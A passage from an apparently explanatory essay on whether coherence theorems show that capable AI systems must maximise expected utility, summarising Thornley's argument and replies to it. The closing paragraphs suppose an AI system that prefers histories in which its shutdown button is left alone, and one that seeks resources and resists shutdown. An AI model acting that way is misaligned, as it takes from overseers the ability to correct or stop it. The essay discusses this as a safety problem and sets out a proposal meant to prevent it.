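The theorem isn't about exploitation, and it doesn't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences will lose anything. Thornley finds similar problems with the other candidates. Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences, but it isn't about dominated strategies either. Dutch book arguments do show that some agents will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences.

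The complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, the theorem is that a way of responding to observations avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of non-zero probabilities to all circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be.

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for completeness and the other conditions aren't theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how agents choose. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume that preferences are complete. So if the argument for completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

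Oliver Habryka objected that Thornley's title is misleading. He argued that one could equally say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because Kenneth Arrow's theorem also depends on disputable assumptions. Thornley answered that the label doesn't matter, since no theorem supports the step from avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility. Another commenter said it is reasonable to ask whether Arrow's assumptions hold for a particular voting system, and gave approval voting as a possible way around them. This seems right. A theorem with conditions is still a theorem, but anyone who applies it to AI has to show that AI systems will meet the conditions.

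Shah objected that people always leave out some assumptions when they put a theorem into plain English, so omitting completeness and transitivity was a harmless shortcut. Thornley replies in a later discussion, *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, that the omission isn't harmless, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

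Gustafsson also replied to Thornley with his objection that lost options shouldn't affect what an agent chooses now. Thornley answered that Gustafsson is discussing what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is about what capable systems will do. An AI system might follow Thornley's rule, and so avoid the loss, even if rationality doesn't require it to.

One commenter on Thornley's essay suggested that a system might have to think for a hundred times as long to fill some of the gaps in its preferences properly. If it filled them carelessly instead, its preferences might become intransitive, so trying to become complete could make it exploitable when it wasn't before.

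Wentworth thinks some of Thornley's arguments are slightly wrong, but he agrees that none of the classic theorems leads from "powerful agent" to "expected-utility maximiser" in any interesting sense, because they start from properties that a powerful agent might not have. Any system is efficient at achieving some goal that we make up afterwards, so calling it efficient on that basis is empty. Wentworth instead asks whether it is efficient with resources that we have independent reasons to care about, such as money or energy. The twitching creature maximises a utility function over histories, but it wastes a great deal of energy. Wentworth knows of no theorem about systems that are only approximately efficient, as we should expect real ones to be.

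AI Impacts takes the middle position that coherence arguments can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling anything else out. Training might work this way. Developers who reward a system for its results will tend to penalise it for wasting resources on cycles of swaps that return it to where it started. The pizza agent has no such cycles, so this pressure wouldn't affect it, although it might lose reward by missing improvements that it could have reached in two swaps.

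Developers may also push AI systems towards complete preferences for unrelated reasons. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data used to align AI systems generally come from people who have to say which of two alternatives they prefer, with no option to say that they can't compare them. The system therefore learns from a ranking even where people had none. This is a more direct reason than any of the theorems to expect the system's own preferences to be complete, though it doesn't show that they will be.

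Even if a system maximises expected utility, we can't predict what it will do without knowing what its utility function covers. If the function covers histories, the system might prefer histories in which it leaves its shutdown button alone. Thornley's theorem about when agents will try to influence such a button excludes this possibility by assumption. As Thorstad explains, the theorem supposes that the agent doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button, only about what happens as a result.

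Having gaps doesn't make a system safe either. The pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover disagree about toppings, but both would vote for more money, which can buy either pizza. Similarly, an AI system that couldn't rank two goals might still want resources that helped with both, and resist being shut down before achieving either. To prevent this, Thornley's proposal puts the gaps between trajectories of different lengths.
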